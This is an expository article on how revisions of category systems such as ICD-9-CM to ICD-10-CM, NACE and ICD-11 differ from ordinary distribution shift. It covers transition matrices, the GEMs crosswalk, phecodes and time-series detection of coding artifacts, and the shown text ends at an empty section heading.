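# When the category system changes under a deployed model

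## How a revised category system differs from other kinds of distribution shift

In 1999 the United States began coding causes of death under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's list of diseases and their codes. When statisticians coded the same deaths under both the ninth and tenth revisions, they recorded Alzheimer disease as the underlying cause 58% more often under the tenth, according to *Comparability ratio*, a reference page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anyone who compared 1998 with 1999 without knowing this would have mistaken the coding change for a surge in the disease.

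A category system is the full set of labels in force at a given time, with their definitions and codes. Examples include diagnosis codes, industry codes, the object classes in a driving dataset and a social network's list of prohibited content. Each has a maintainer who occasionally changes it, and a change from one version to the next is called a revision. Revisions can affect prediction models as well as statistics, and researchers have seen sepsis models perform worse after the US changed its diagnosis codes in 2015. Machine learning has a large literature on distribution shift, in which models fail because new data no longer resemble their training data. A revision produces some of the same symptoms, but most of that literature assumes that the labels themselves don't change.

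### The three standard kinds of shift

A classifier is a program that takes an input, X, and returns a label, Y, from a list its developers fixed in advance. The input might be a doctor's note and the label a diagnosis. Developers train the program on examples that people have already labelled, adjusting it until its labels mostly match the ones people gave. The trained program, called a model, then labels new inputs, usually without anyone supplying the right answers.

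*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) defines the usual kinds of distribution shift by which factor of the joint distribution P(X,Y) changes between the old cases and the new ones. The joint distribution factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y) is how common each label is. P(Y|X) is the chance that a given label is correct for a given input, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs with a given label look like.

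In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, a clinic starts to see older patients, but a given note still calls for the same diagnosis. In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, migraine becomes more common, but migraine notes read the same as before. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) relies on the assumption that P(X|Y) stays the same to estimate the new P(Y), which can then be used to correct the model's outputs.

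Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same note now needs a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) says this can happen when classes depend on a frame of reference (for example, "high income").

All these definitions assume a fixed list of labels. The assumption is easy to miss because it is built into the notation, but *Distribution-Based Categorization of Classifier Transfer Learning* (2017) explicitly assumes that the number of classes is the same before and after the shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls covariate and label shift the most popular assumptions in the field and reports that critics find them insufficient for common tasks. It studies a broader kind of shift that combines the two, but still uses one common set of labels.

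### A revision replaces the labels

When a maintainer revises a category system, a new list of labels, Y′, replaces the old list, Y. Asking whether P(Y|X) has changed then makes little sense, because the labels before and after the revision differ. A label that first appears in Y′ had no probability before the revision, and a stale model, one still applying the old version, cannot output it.

When a category system is revised, the maintainer announces the date, publishes the new definitions and often supplies a crosswalk, a table of which old categories correspond to which new ones. Analysts have none of this information in ordinary drift. Any revision can be described mathematically as concept drift by pooling the old and new lists and giving every new label probability zero until the changeover, but that description leaves out most of what an analyst knows.

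Researchers in computer vision have drawn the distinction most explicitly. *TACS* (Gong, Danelljan and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual methods for adapting an image model to a new setting assume that the old and new settings share the same labels. It describes three ways this assumption can fail. A class may be new, a coarse class such as "person" may be split into "pedestrian" and "rider", or classes may overlap without nesting, as "vehicle" and "bicycle" do with "car" and "cycle". *DynAlign* (2025) treats a difference in image distribution and a difference in label sets as two separate conditions. When only the labels are revised, only the second condition holds.

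In that case P(X) has not changed, so drift detectors that monitor only the inputs cannot detect the shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) makes the related point that ratios of input densities then cannot help correct for it.

The distinction between a revised category system and concept drift is less clear when a maintainer keeps the old names or codes but changes what they cover. The list looks the same, but P(Y|X) has changed, which fits the textbook definition of concept drift. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) simulates concept drift by permuting the labels and leaving the inputs unchanged, which is a fair imitation of a maintainer reassigning old codes to new categories.

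### The transition matrix

Suppose every item has an old label and would also receive a new one. Let $T_{ij}$ be the share of old category i that lands in new category j. Each row of T sums to one, since every item has to go somewhere. If $p_i$ is the share of all items in old category i, the share in new category j is

$$p'_j = \sum_i p_i T_{ij}$$

Huang (2024), in *Crossmaps*, builds a framework for converting official statistics around a matrix whose rows should each sum to one. A row that doesn't sum to one identifies the category with the mistake. Comparing grand totals before and after conversion is a weaker check, because many wrong matrices preserve the total. Huang also multiplies matrices to carry data across two successive revisions. This assumes that items in each category of the middle version behave alike wherever they came from, which need not be true.

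Take an invented clinic with 1,000 headache records, 200 under "migraine" and 800 under "other headache". A revision broadens "migraine" a little and creates "tension headache". Nobody edits the records and nobody new falls ill. Coders go through the same 1,000 again under the new definitions:

| Old label | New: migraine | New: tension headache | New: other headache | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
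| Migraine | 180 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Other headache | 80 | 120 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 140 | 600 | 1,000 |

The first row of T is therefore 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the second is 0.1, 0.15 and 0.75. For migraine the formula gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A chart of migraine prevalence would jump from 20% to 26% on the day of the changeover.

A model trained on the old labels might get 90% of each old category right, or 900 records in all. After the revision, it gives the same answer for every record as before. Against the new labels, it gets none of the 140 tension headaches right. If its mistakes are spread evenly within each old category, it gets 162 of the 180 records that stayed under migraine and 540 of the 600 that stayed under "other headache". It also gets 8 of the 80 that moved into migraine, because it had already wrongly called those 8 migraine. The total is 710, so its measured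 accuracy falls from 90% to 71%. Even a model that predicted every old label correctly would match only 780 of the new labels, so more training on the old labels cannot close the gap.

### Why a matrix from one place can be wrong in another

It is tempting to treat T as a property of the two category systems, something the maintainer could work out once and publish. Only part of it is. Write x for an individual item:

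$$T_{ij} = \sum_x P(x \mid i)\, P(j \mid x)$$

The term $P(j \mid x)$ represents the new category rules, so it is the same at every site that applies them properly. The term $P(x \mid i)$ describes the records in old category i, which differ from site to site. Suppose a second clinic also has 200 migraines and 800 other headaches, but 40% of its "other headache" records are tension headaches, compared with 15% at the first clinic. The first clinic's matrix predicts 140 tension headaches at the second clinic, but coders would find 340.

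Whether T carries over from one clinic to another therefore depends on which standard shift separates them. If the second clinic differed only by label shift, with more migraine but the same sort of cases under each old label, $P(x \mid i)$ would be the same and the borrowed matrix would work. Most other differences between sites change the mix of cases within the old categories, so they change T too.

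*On the error of backcast estimates using conversion matrices* (Arbués and López, 2011) works through an example from Spain's statistics office. The European industry classification, NACE, used to put food and beverages in one division and now gives beverages their own. Statisticians who estimate the beverage share from December sales get a figure that is too small for the summer, when people buy more drinks. The remedy is a separate conversion matrix for each calendar month. Across industrial divisions, the relative error of the converted turnover figures ran from zero to 42%, with beverages at about 15%. The paper's proposed formula for predicting these errors ranked the divisions fairly well, but its least demanding version overstated the errors by a factor of about three.

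Other producers of statistics give similar warnings. CDC cautions against applying its national ratios to particular age, race or sex groups, whose causes of death may differ. The Washington State Department of Health adds that the way staff query physicians about causes of death changes over time. It also relays federal advice to use ratios from 1996 death certificates only for 1994 to 1998. Cirillo, of the Sapienza University of Rome, had to assume a stable economic structure to build a NACE conversion matrix from Italian firms' employment. But Buiten, Kampen and Vergouw (2009) found in *Producing historical time series for STS-statistics in NACE Rev.2* that simple methods gave reasonable approximations for the Netherlands, although mixed classes reduced their quality.

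The direct way to estimate T is dual coding, in which people label the same items under both versions. For the current move from NACE Rev. 2 to Rev. 2.1, Eurostat's *Backcasting* calls for business registers with both codes for at least one reference year. Without dual coding, the weights are guesses. In an industrial dataset Huang examined, Romania had reported two industries jointly in 1990, and the preparation script split the combined figure equally between them.

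Totals cannot replace dual coding either. The Alaska Bureau of Vital Statistics' *2000 Annual Report* notes that a cause of death can have the same count under both revisions because equal numbers of deaths moved into and out of it. Many different matrices mapping old categories to new ones are consistent with the same old and new shares.

### The kinds of revision

An analyst can convert an old label to a new one from the label alone if the old label's row in T contains a single 1. If the row contains fractions, someone has to look at the items again. A new label determines the old one only if the new label's column has a single entry above zero.

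The examples below come mostly from four sources. *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, by Cimino, sets out how medical code lists should change. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2022) studies datasets including Mapillary, a collection of street images. *I.M. Matters*, a magazine for internists, explained the new American diagnosis codes in 2013. KSH, Hungary's statistics office, publishes correspondence tables for NACE.

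| Kind | Example | Does the old label alone give the new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename | "Pacemaker" becomes "implantable pacemaker" (Cimino) | Yes |
| Addition | "Percutaneous pacemaker" joins the list (Cimino) | Yes, unless an old category already held such items |
| Retirement | Coders stop using "non-A-non-B hepatitis" (Cimino) | Only if one successor covers all of it |
| Split | One atrial fibrillation code becomes four (I.M. Matters) | No |
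| Merge | "Child" and "police-officer" go into "special-subject" (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, but there is no way back |
| Boundary move | "Sidewalk" stops covering driveways (Lin and colleagues) | No |
| Code reuse | 01.12 meant vegetables and now means rice (KSH) | Not without knowing the version |

Real revisions mix these kinds of change. NACE code 01.11 kept its number and most of its cereals, but according to KSH, rice moved to 01.12, potatoes and sugar beet moved to 01.13, and green peas and beans came in from the old 01.12. An analyst who knows the version therefore knows what an old 01.12 meant, but can't tell from the old code alone where each farm belongs now.

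Renaming a category can also change its meaning. Cimino warns against renaming "non-A-non-B hepatitis" to "hepatitis C", because a patient given the old diagnosis in 1980 did not necessarily have hepatitis C. Cimino also objects to "not elsewhere classified" categories. They are defined only by what the rest of the list leaves out, so each addition elsewhere shrinks them, even though their own entries stay the same.

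Sometimes a maintainer changes the attribute used to divide cases into categories. The American version of ICD-9 sorted spotting in pregnancy by episode of care, while that of ICD-10 sorts it by trimester, as the mapping guide from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, explains. Conversion fails in both directions because an old code that records a delivery doesn't give the trimester, and the trimester in a new code doesn't give the episode of care.

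Errors from code reuse are easy to miss because an old code still looks valid. I.M. Matters (2013) warned that some of the new American diagnosis codes duplicated old codes for external causes of injury but had different meanings. Benes, in *Risk of Duplicate ICD Codes for Orthopedic and Injury Related Research*, raised the same concern about studies whose data span the switch from old codes to new. Maintainers mostly avoid reusing codes. Reich, Ostropolets and colleagues maintain a shared vocabulary for health databases in 34 countries. In *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies* (2024), they report finding reuse mainly in American billing, drug and hospital payment codes. They give each meaning its own identifier and range of valid dates, and keep retired codes with an end date.

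### Codes as inputs and codes as answers

The revisions discussed so far are label-side, meaning they change the categories a model predicts. An input-side revision changes categories the model uses as input features, while the meaning of its predictions stays the same.

A model that predicts death within thirty days from a patient's diagnosis codes might learn a weight for 427.31, the old code for atrial fibrillation. After the changeover, 427.31 no longer appears, and unless someone translates the new codes, the model treats every patient as free of the condition. The meaning of the label, death, hasn't changed, but the inputs have changed abruptly. A monitor that counts input codes should detect this within days, though it would detect nothing if the revision affected only the labels. For a model that predicts a patient's next diagnosis codes from earlier ones, both the inputs and the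 labels change.

Input-side revisions also affect people who don't train models. In *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation*, members of the same health data network reported that changes to the hierarchy of SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology, had altered the sets of concepts they built. Some codes also moved to different database tables, which affected whether later queries retrieved them.

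### Changes in the people who label

A revision takes effect on a set date, but the people who apply it adjust gradually. In the invented clinic, coders might at first leave half of the tension headaches under "other headache" out of habit. The clinic would record 70 tension headaches in the early months and 140 once everyone had learned the new category. Tension headaches would appear to double, even though neither the patients nor the definitions had changed during that time.

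This calls for a second matrix. If $B_{jk}$ is the share of new category j that labellers actually record as k, the recorded shares are

$$r_k = \sum_i \sum_j p_i T_{ij} B_{jk}$$

T comes from the revision itself, while B comes from the labellers and can drift for years after T has taken effect. Dual coding by careful specialists measures T but reveals little about B in an ordinary clinic. In a time series, the revision should appear as an immediate change in level at the known date, and learning as a slope afterwards. The two are rarely easy to separate, since labellers may prepare early or all learn in the same week.

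The revision can also change the records. I.M. Matters told physicians that the new codes would require complete documentation and encourage greater specificity. If doctors respond by writing fuller notes, a model that reads those notes faces a covariate shift (a change in X) as well as the revised codes.

### Class-incremental learning

Class-incremental learning is an established field of machine learning in which the list of labels grows. A model learns some classes, then more, and researchers test whether it still recognises the early ones. Lin and colleagues distinguish this from a revision. Class-incremental learning typically assumes that the new classes are unrelated to the old ones, and it allows the model only a small store of past examples, so forgetting becomes the main difficulty. After a revision, the new classes usually split or recombine the old ones, and the organisation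 normally still has its old data and no longer needs answers in the old categories.

An old label gives useful information about the new one. A photograph with the old label "dog" cannot show a breed of cat, so the old label narrows the choice of new labels even when it does not determine which one is correct. Lin and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that the classes form a tree in which every new class has exactly one parent, so every column of T has only one entry above zero. The changes to Mapillary did not fit such a tree. The dataset grew from 66 classes in its 2017 version to 116 in its 2021 version, and objects from a single old class sometimes received finer labels and sometimes merged into a new class with objects from other old classes.

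## Mapping ICD-9-CM diagnosis codes to ICD-10-CM

The ICD divides diseases and injuries into chapters, blocks and categories. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the international version so that countries can track diseases the same way, and many countries add their own detail. The American version has the suffix CM, for "clinical modification", and comes from the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of CDC. Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues (2019) explain in *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* that such modifications adapt the classification to other uses, such as paying hospitals and doctors. The international ICD-10 has only about 8,000 categories. Fung, Pickett and colleagues (2021) say in *Comparative Analysis of ICD-10-CM with ICD-11 for Morbidity Coding* that it is not precise enough to describe clinical details.

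*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) counts 14,567 allowable ICD-9-CM codes in 2015 and 71,486 allowable ICD-10-CM codes in 2017. The new codes are spread unevenly across chapters. In a later count of 72,184 codes by Fung and colleagues, 40,654 are in the chapter on injuries and poisoning, where a code can specify the side of the body and whether the visit is the initial encounter. The chapter on respiratory diseases has 341.

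The United States adopted ICD-10-CM long after it began using ICD-10 for death certificates. The change was originally planned for 2013, but it was delayed twice and took effect on 1 October 2015. Ellis and colleagues examined insurance claims covering at least 18 million people in every month from 2010 to 2017, and found that 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015 already had ICD-10-CM codes. An analyst can therefore nearly always tell the code version from the date of service.

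Coders took longer to adjust. Kusnoor and colleagues cite an analysis that found the average time to code an inpatient record fell from 43.7 minutes in October 2015 to about 37.5 minutes in July 2016. If coders were still getting faster after nine months, their choice of codes may also have been changing.

### The General Equivalence Mappings

CMS and NCHS published an official crosswalk called the General Equivalence Mappings, or GEMs. Clinicians and coding experts spent three years building it by hand, according to *On embedding-based automatic mapping of clinical classification system* (Purja Pun, Obst and colleagues, 2026). Its forward file lists every ICD-9-CM code with its possible ICD-10-CM translations, and its backward file lists every ICD-10-CM code with its possible ICD-9-CM translations. A hospital would start with the forward file to convert its old records to ICD-10-CM. If it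 has a stale model that reads ICD-9-CM codes, it needs the backward file to translate each new record for that model.

Reversing one file does not produce the other. The forward file omits any ICD-10-CM code that its makers did not consider a plausible translation of an ICD-9-CM code, and the backward file omits ICD-9-CM codes for the same reason. The user's guide, NCHS's *Diagnosis Code Set General Equivalence Mappings* (2018), warns that "GEMs are not crosswalks", because it uses that word only for tables that give each code a single counterpart. Users are expected to choose among the listed translations according to their purpose.

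Each row of a file contains a source code, a target code and five digits. A technical guide from the US health department (HHS), HHS's *General Equivalence Mappings Documentation for Technical Users*, defines the digits as follows:

| Digit | Name | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Approximate | The codes are equivalent and translate only to each other | The codes are not equivalent |
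| Second | No map | A translation exists | No acceptable translation exists |
| Third | Combination | The target code is a complete translation | The translation needs several target codes together |
| Fourth | Scenario | Not a combination | Which variant of the combination this row belongs to |
| Fifth | Choice list | Not a combination | Which part of the combination this code can fill |

The ICD-9-CM code for bile duct obstruction, 576.2, exactly matches K83.1 in ICD-10-CM, so the digits are 00000 in both directions. V64.41, the ICD-9-CM code for a keyhole operation that the surgeon converted to open surgery, has no acceptable translation, so the target field contains "NoDx" and the digits are 11000.

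Combinations, where one code translates to several codes together, are harder for software to handle. The ICD-10-CM code R65.21 means severe sepsis with septic shock, but ICD-9-CM had no single code for both. The backward file gives R65.21 two rows, one for 995.92 (severe sepsis) with the digits 10111 and one for 785.52 (septic shock) with 10112. The last digit shows that the codes belong to different choice lists, so a complete translation needs one code from each. A program that keeps only the first row would lose the septic shock diagnosis.

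The first digit depends on everything that coders should file under a code, including what the instructional notes and index assign to it, so two codes with the same title don't always match. For example, "other specified bacterial diseases" is A48.8 in ICD-10-CM and 040.89 in ICD-9-CM. HHS marks the pair as approximate because A48.8 includes rhinoscleroma, a bacterial infection that had its own code in ICD-9-CM.

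The GEMs do not give the frequency of each translation. For microscopic hematuria (blood in the urine visible only under a microscope), the forward file lists R31.1, R31.21 and R31.29 as translations of 599.72 but does not show how many patients belong under each. The file therefore suggests which entries in a row of the transition matrix T might be above zero, but does not give their values.

### Why a round trip can end at a different code

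Suppose a patient has a torn right renal artery, which supplies the right kidney. A coder using ICD-10-CM records S35.411A, "laceration of right renal artery, initial encounter". The backward file maps this code to 902.41, "injury to renal artery". The old code does not record the side of the body or the type of injury, so the translation loses both.

To return to ICD-10-CM, an analyst looks up 902.41 in the forward file and finds one row:

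| Source | Target | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| 90241 | S35403A | 10000 |

S35.403A is "unspecified injury of unspecified renal artery, initial encounter", so the conversion has turned a laceration on the right into an unspecified injury on an unspecified side. This happens because, under a rule HHS states, the file lists only the vague option when the target system has both specific and vague options and the code being mapped gives no basis for choosing a specific one.

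The rule is sensible for translating a single record because it avoids inventing detail, but it is risky for building a list of codes. A researcher who used only the forward file to find the new codes for renal artery injury (902.41) would get S35.403A and miss the codes for lacerations of the right and left renal arteries. The NCHS guide describes a remedy called reverse lookup, in which the user searches the backward file for every ICD-10-CM code that maps to 902.41.

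Translating a code from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM and back can also fail to return the original code. ICD-9-CM code 642.62 means eclampsia (seizures caused by a disorder of pregnancy) in a patient who delivered and had a complication after the birth. The forward file maps it to O15.2, "eclampsia in the puerperium" (the weeks after birth). The HHS guide lists four translations of O15.2 back into ICD-9-CM (642.44, 642.64, 642.72 and 642.74), and none of them is the original code.

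The cause is the same switch from episode of care to stage of pregnancy that affected the codes for spotting. Because the two are unrelated, HHS says the GEMs could justifiably have offered every old code for placenta previa as a translation of every new one. The GEMs instead follow rules that limit the number of alternatives. One rule pairs the "unspecified" codes of the two systems even though their meanings differ.

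*Transition to international classification of disease version 10, clinical modification* sorts ICD-9-CM codes into five groups by how they map to ICD-10-CM. Four are straightforward: equivalent codes, splits, merges and codes with no counterpart. The fifth is "convoluted", meaning the links between the two systems are tangled in both directions. Kusnoor and colleagues cite an analysis by Boyd and colleagues of 24,008 billing diagnoses from Illinois Medicaid, the state's public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In that analysis, 36% of the mappings were convoluted.

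### Reconciling the exact-match rates

Published figures for exact matches differ by a factor of about five. Ellis and colleagues cite 5% for ICD-9-CM codes that map one to one to ICD-10-CM. *Bridging the Version Gap* (Liu and Nguyen, 2026), a paper about training models on both versions, cites 24.3% for ICD-9-CM codes with exact matches in ICD-10-CM. That figure comes from Fung and colleagues, who took it from the GEMs. As worded, both percentages describe mapping from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM.

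The difference probably comes from the denominator. If 24.3% of the 14,567 old codes have an exact match, there are about 3,540 exact pairs. An exact match is mutual, because the first digit is 0 only when two codes translate solely to each other in both files. The same 3,540 pairs must therefore appear in the backward file. Niyirora (2021), in *Entropic measures of complexity in a new medical coding system*, counted 69,823 ICD-10-CM codes in the 2015 version of that file:

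$$\frac{3{,}540}{14{,}567} \approx 24.3\% \qquad\qquad \frac{3{,}540}{69{,}823} \approx 5.1\%$$

The second figure is 5.0% when the denominator is the 71,486 ICD-10-CM codes of 2017. So the 5% is most likely the share of ICD-10-CM codes that have an exact match in ICD-9-CM, with the two versions accidentally swapped in the sentence. If it described ICD-9-CM codes, there would be only about 730 exact pairs, which contradicts Fung and colleagues' count.

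The phrase "one to one" is also confusing because some people apply it to any code with a single listed translation, exact or approximate. Niyirora uses it this way, and measures a translation's uncertainty as the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate codes, which is zero when there is only one. The uncertainty is zero for at least three quarters of the old codes in the forward file, although one code has more than 500 candidates. Only 24.3% of old codes have an exact match, so about half of all old codes, including the renal artery code, must have a single approximate translation.

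When old records are converted, about a quarter of the old codes therefore have an exact equivalent. When new records are fed to an old model, only about one in twenty of the new codes does, but many of the others are still useful because, like the laceration code, they lose detail that the old model never had. Neither percentage accounts for how often doctors use each code, so the share of records that translate exactly could be much higher or lower at a particular hospital.

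### Phecodes as a common set of categories

An analyst can map both versions to a third, coarser set of codes, such as phecodes, instead of translating one version into the other. A single phecode for depression, for example, covers several ICD-9-CM codes. Researchers developed phecodes for genetic studies that test one variant against many diseases at once. *Mapping ICD-10 and ICD-10-CM Codes to Phecodes* (Wu, Gifford and colleagues, 2019) extended a version with 1,866 phecodes to the new codes.

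Wu and colleagues mapped 87% of all ICD-10-CM codes to at least one phecode, and 94% of the codes that doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had used. They matched 515 codes to phecodes by their descriptions and mapped nearly all the others through ICD-9-CM, using the GEMs (including approximate rows) and other medical vocabularies. Mistakes in the GEMs can therefore carry over into the phecode map, though many have no effect because phecodes are coarse. For example, a translation can lose the side of the body without affecting the result if the phecode doesn't record it.

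To test the map, the team followed 357,728 Vanderbilt patients who had at least one diagnosis code in each of two 18-month windows. The first ran from January 2014 to June 2015, under ICD-9-CM, and the second from January 2016 to June 2017, under ICD-10-CM. The researchers skipped the six months in between to reduce the effects of the changeover. They then counted how many patients with a disease in the first window also had it in the second:

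| Disease | Share of first-window patients found again |
|---|---|
| Hypertension, hyperlipidemia (high blood fats), type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes | 70–75% for each |
| Intestinal infection | Under 10% |

This is roughly what one would expect if the map works. Chronic diseases persist, whereas most people recover from an intestinal infection, so the team used it as a negative control. Two team members also read the records of 30 patients whose hypertension, hyperlipidemia or type 2 diabetes had apparently vanished. None of the 30 had a relevant ICD-10-CM code in the second window, so the map had not discarded one. Eight had received the code outside the window, and ten had made fewer than two visits or had seen only specialists. For example, one patient with hypertension saw only a neurologist.

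The comparison has no pair of windows that both fall under ICD-9-CM, so it cannot show how many patients would have dropped out without a revision. It also follows only people who already had the disease. If a category became broader in 2015, these patients would stay in it and the 70–75% figure would be just as high, while new patients would raise the total. Coarse categories do not prevent this, and Ellis and colleagues found sudden changes of 20% or more in about one in six categories of two other widely used groupings.

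Phecodes worked better for their original purpose, genetic association studies. Wu and colleagues tested a genetic variant known to raise the risk of heart disease in 13,900 adults, once using ICD-9-CM codes and once using ICD-10-CM codes. The odds ratio for coronary atherosclerosis was 1.60 with both versions, and the odds ratio for chronic ischemic heart disease was 1.56 with ICD-9-CM and 1.47 with ICD-10-CM. Such a study compares carriers with non-carriers under the same version, so a change in the total number of cases need not affect the odds ratio much.

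### Yearly updates

Liu and Nguyen note that CMS updates ICD-10-CM every year, and that a model with a predefined list of labels has trouble with codes that are added or removed. The total grew from 69,823 codes in the 2015 mapping files to 71,486 in 2017 and to 72,184 in the count that Fung and colleagues published in 2021.

These totals show only net growth, not how many codes were deleted. Fung and colleagues selected 962 of the most frequently used codes from 2017 Medicare claims and 2015 to 2020 Nebraska hospital records, but had to exclude 19 that had become obsolete. So about 2% of even the common codes had gone out of use within a few years. A yearly update is far smaller than the 2015 change, but it can still eliminate an input that a model depends on.

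CMS originally committed to maintaining the GEMs, the official mappings, for at least three years after the planned 2013 changeover. The last update came in 2018, according to *ICD-10-CM GEMs & RMs*, a page from Find-A-Code, which sells coding tools. ICD-10-CM codes created after that have no official translation into ICD-9-CM, so anyone still running a model on the old codes has to supply one.

Language models may reduce that work. Purja Pun and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each code. They combined the description with the code's position in the hierarchy to make a vector, then chose the code in the other version with the most similar vector. If that code was a heading, such as "typhoid fever", the language model picked one of the specific codes beneath it or rejected them all. With descriptions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, these vectors raised the share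 of correct first choices by an average of 6.5 percentage points over a method that used only the official code titles.

The test covered three chapters and mostly scored one-to-one mappings. When a code had several correct translations, finding any one of them counted as success. A good score therefore does not show that the method can handle a case like septic shock, where a partial translation is wrong.

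### ICD-11 and its combinable codes

WHO adopted ICD-11 in 2019, and it became available for use in January 2022. By August 2023, at least 35 countries were using it for purposes such as recording causes of death, cancer registration and reimbursement (Fung, Pickett and colleagues, 2023, *A practical strategy to use the ICD-11 for morbidity coding*).

For people who build models, the main new feature of ICD-11 is postcoordination, which lets coders combine codes to express a meaning that no single code has. A main code, called a stem code, can take extension codes for details such as anatomy. For example, tuberculosis of the prostate is 1B12.5&XA63E5, where 1B12.5 means tuberculosis of the genitourinary system and XA63E5 means prostate gland. Coders can also join two stem codes, as in GC08.0/MG50.27 for a urinary infection with a drug-resistant strain of *E. coli*.

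A classifier for ICD-9-CM or ICD-10-CM can have one output for each code, but ICD-11 has far too many valid code combinations to list, with over 14,500 extension codes alone. A model would have to predict the individual codes and how they combine. An evaluator would also have to decide whether the right stem code with a missing extension counts as correct.

How much of each entry is scored can change measured accuracy considerably, even for human coders. *Methodologies and key considerations for implementing the International Classification of Diseases-11th revision* describes a pilot in which 59 Chinese hospitals coded 3.7 million diagnoses over two months. In an accompanying coding exam, accuracy was 92.2% when the assessors considered only one stem code and 82.9% when they considered the whole entry.

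Fung and colleagues tested how well ICD-11 could replace ICD-10-CM. Two terminologists independently recoded 943 common, non-obsolete ICD-10-CM codes in ICD-11, then settled their differences. A single ICD-11 code captured the full meaning of 23.5% of them, and a combination of codes captured another 8.6%. The remaining 67.9% lost some meaning, most often the episode of care, such as "initial encounter", for which ICD-11 had no extension code. The team estimated that adding nine extension codes and allowing left or right to be specified for body parts would raise the share with full representation from 32% to 59%.

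They concluded that moving to ICD-11 might be no more disruptive than the 2015 change, in which only 24.3% of codes had exact matches. The comparison is loose because the 24.3% covers every ICD-9-CM code, whereas the ICD-11 figures were calculated from a selection of common codes, without counting differences such as the word "unspecified". The selection also includes 363 injury codes, none of which ICD-11 could fully represent. The average across chapters was much higher, at 47% for single codes, so a hospital that treats few injuries might find the change easier than the overall figure suggests.

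Measures calculated from the codes will also need checking. *Assessing the impact of transitioning to 11th revision* examined two standard scores that summarise a patient's other illnesses, using hospital records that could be expressed in ICD-11. Changing the ICD version could alter the distribution of scores in the population and the weight an illness should have when a score is recalculated.

The United States has been slow to prepare for ICD-11. In April 2024, *Urgent Need for a Central Coordinating Entity for Planning and Adopting ICD-11*, from the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics (NCVHS), which advises the health department, asked the department to put one adequately funded office in charge of ICD-11 for coding illness and to appoint a representative to WHO in the meantime. The committee argued that the many Americans in WHO's working groups had no common direction,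 and that other countries could agree to constrain ICD-11's structure in ways that disadvantaged the United States. It had made recommendations in 2019 and 2021 and was concerned by the lack of follow-up.

The timing of the move to ICD-11 depends partly on whether the United States writes another clinical modification. NCVHS had warned that doing so would lengthen the timetable, and Fung and colleagues suggest options that would take less work, such as modifying only the chapters that differ most or maintaining an American set of extension codes. In 2026 American hospitals were still using ICD-10-CM, and Liu and Nguyen described the move as anticipated.

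## Disease, overdose and injury counts that jumped in October 2015

Patients' health was about the same the day after American doctors and hospitals switched to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015 as the day before. If the recorded number of people with a disease jumped that month, the most likely cause was therefore a change in how cases were recorded, coded or counted. Dual coding, in which the same record is coded in both versions, would show this directly. Large billing databases usually hold each record in only one version, so researchers have looked for breaks in the monthly counts instead.

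### Interrupted time series regression

Researchers look for these breaks with interrupted time series regression, a method more often used to evaluate health policies. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate it on Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places, after which hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by 11%. For a coding switch, the method fits one line to the months before the switch and another to the months after:

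$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 X_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) X_t + s_{m(t)} + \varepsilon_t$$

$Y_t$ is the count or rate in month t, and $t_0$ is the month of the switch. $X_t$ is 0 before the switch and 1 from then on. Suppose a clinic has 100 migraine patients a month at the start of 2010 and gains one more each month. In October 2015, month 70, the count jumps by 20, then grows by 1.5 a month.

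| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | Level at the start | 100 |
| $\beta_1$ | Trend: the change per month before the switch | 1 |
| $\beta_2$ | Level change: the jump at the switch | 20 |
| $\beta_3$ | Slope change: the new trend minus the old one | 0.5 |
| $s_{m(t)}$ | Season: a fixed adjustment for each calendar month | 0 |
| $\varepsilon_t$ | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained | 0 |

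If the old trend had continued, the clinic would have had 170 patients in October 2015. It had 190, and $\beta_2$ is the difference.

The 2016 tutorial multiplied $X_t$ by $t$ instead of $(t - t_0)$, a mistake that Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2020) fixed in a corrigendum. Both formulas give the same two lines, but in the original, $\beta_2$ is the gap between the lines extended back to month 0. For the clinic that gap is −15, so a reader would mistake a jump of 20 for a fall of 15.

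The seasonal term matters because many illnesses vary with the time of year. October also has 3% more days than September, so patients have more chances to see a doctor. Neighbouring months tend to have similar counts for reasons the model leaves out. An analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident in the result, so some studies let each month's error depend on earlier ones.

The regression can show that a series broke in a given month, but not why. Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn that another event at the same time could have caused the break. They suggest comparing the series with one that the change could not have affected, or studying places that adopted the change at different times. The second was impossible here because the whole country switched on the same day. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also advise researchers to decide beforehand whether to expect a jump, a change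 in slope or a temporary dip, because choosing after seeing the data makes chance findings more likely.

A large level change in exactly October 2015 is fairly strong evidence of an artifact, since few diseases become much more common within a month. A slope change is weaker evidence because new treatments, drug epidemics and many other things can gradually change a trend.

### Three groupers applied to the same claims

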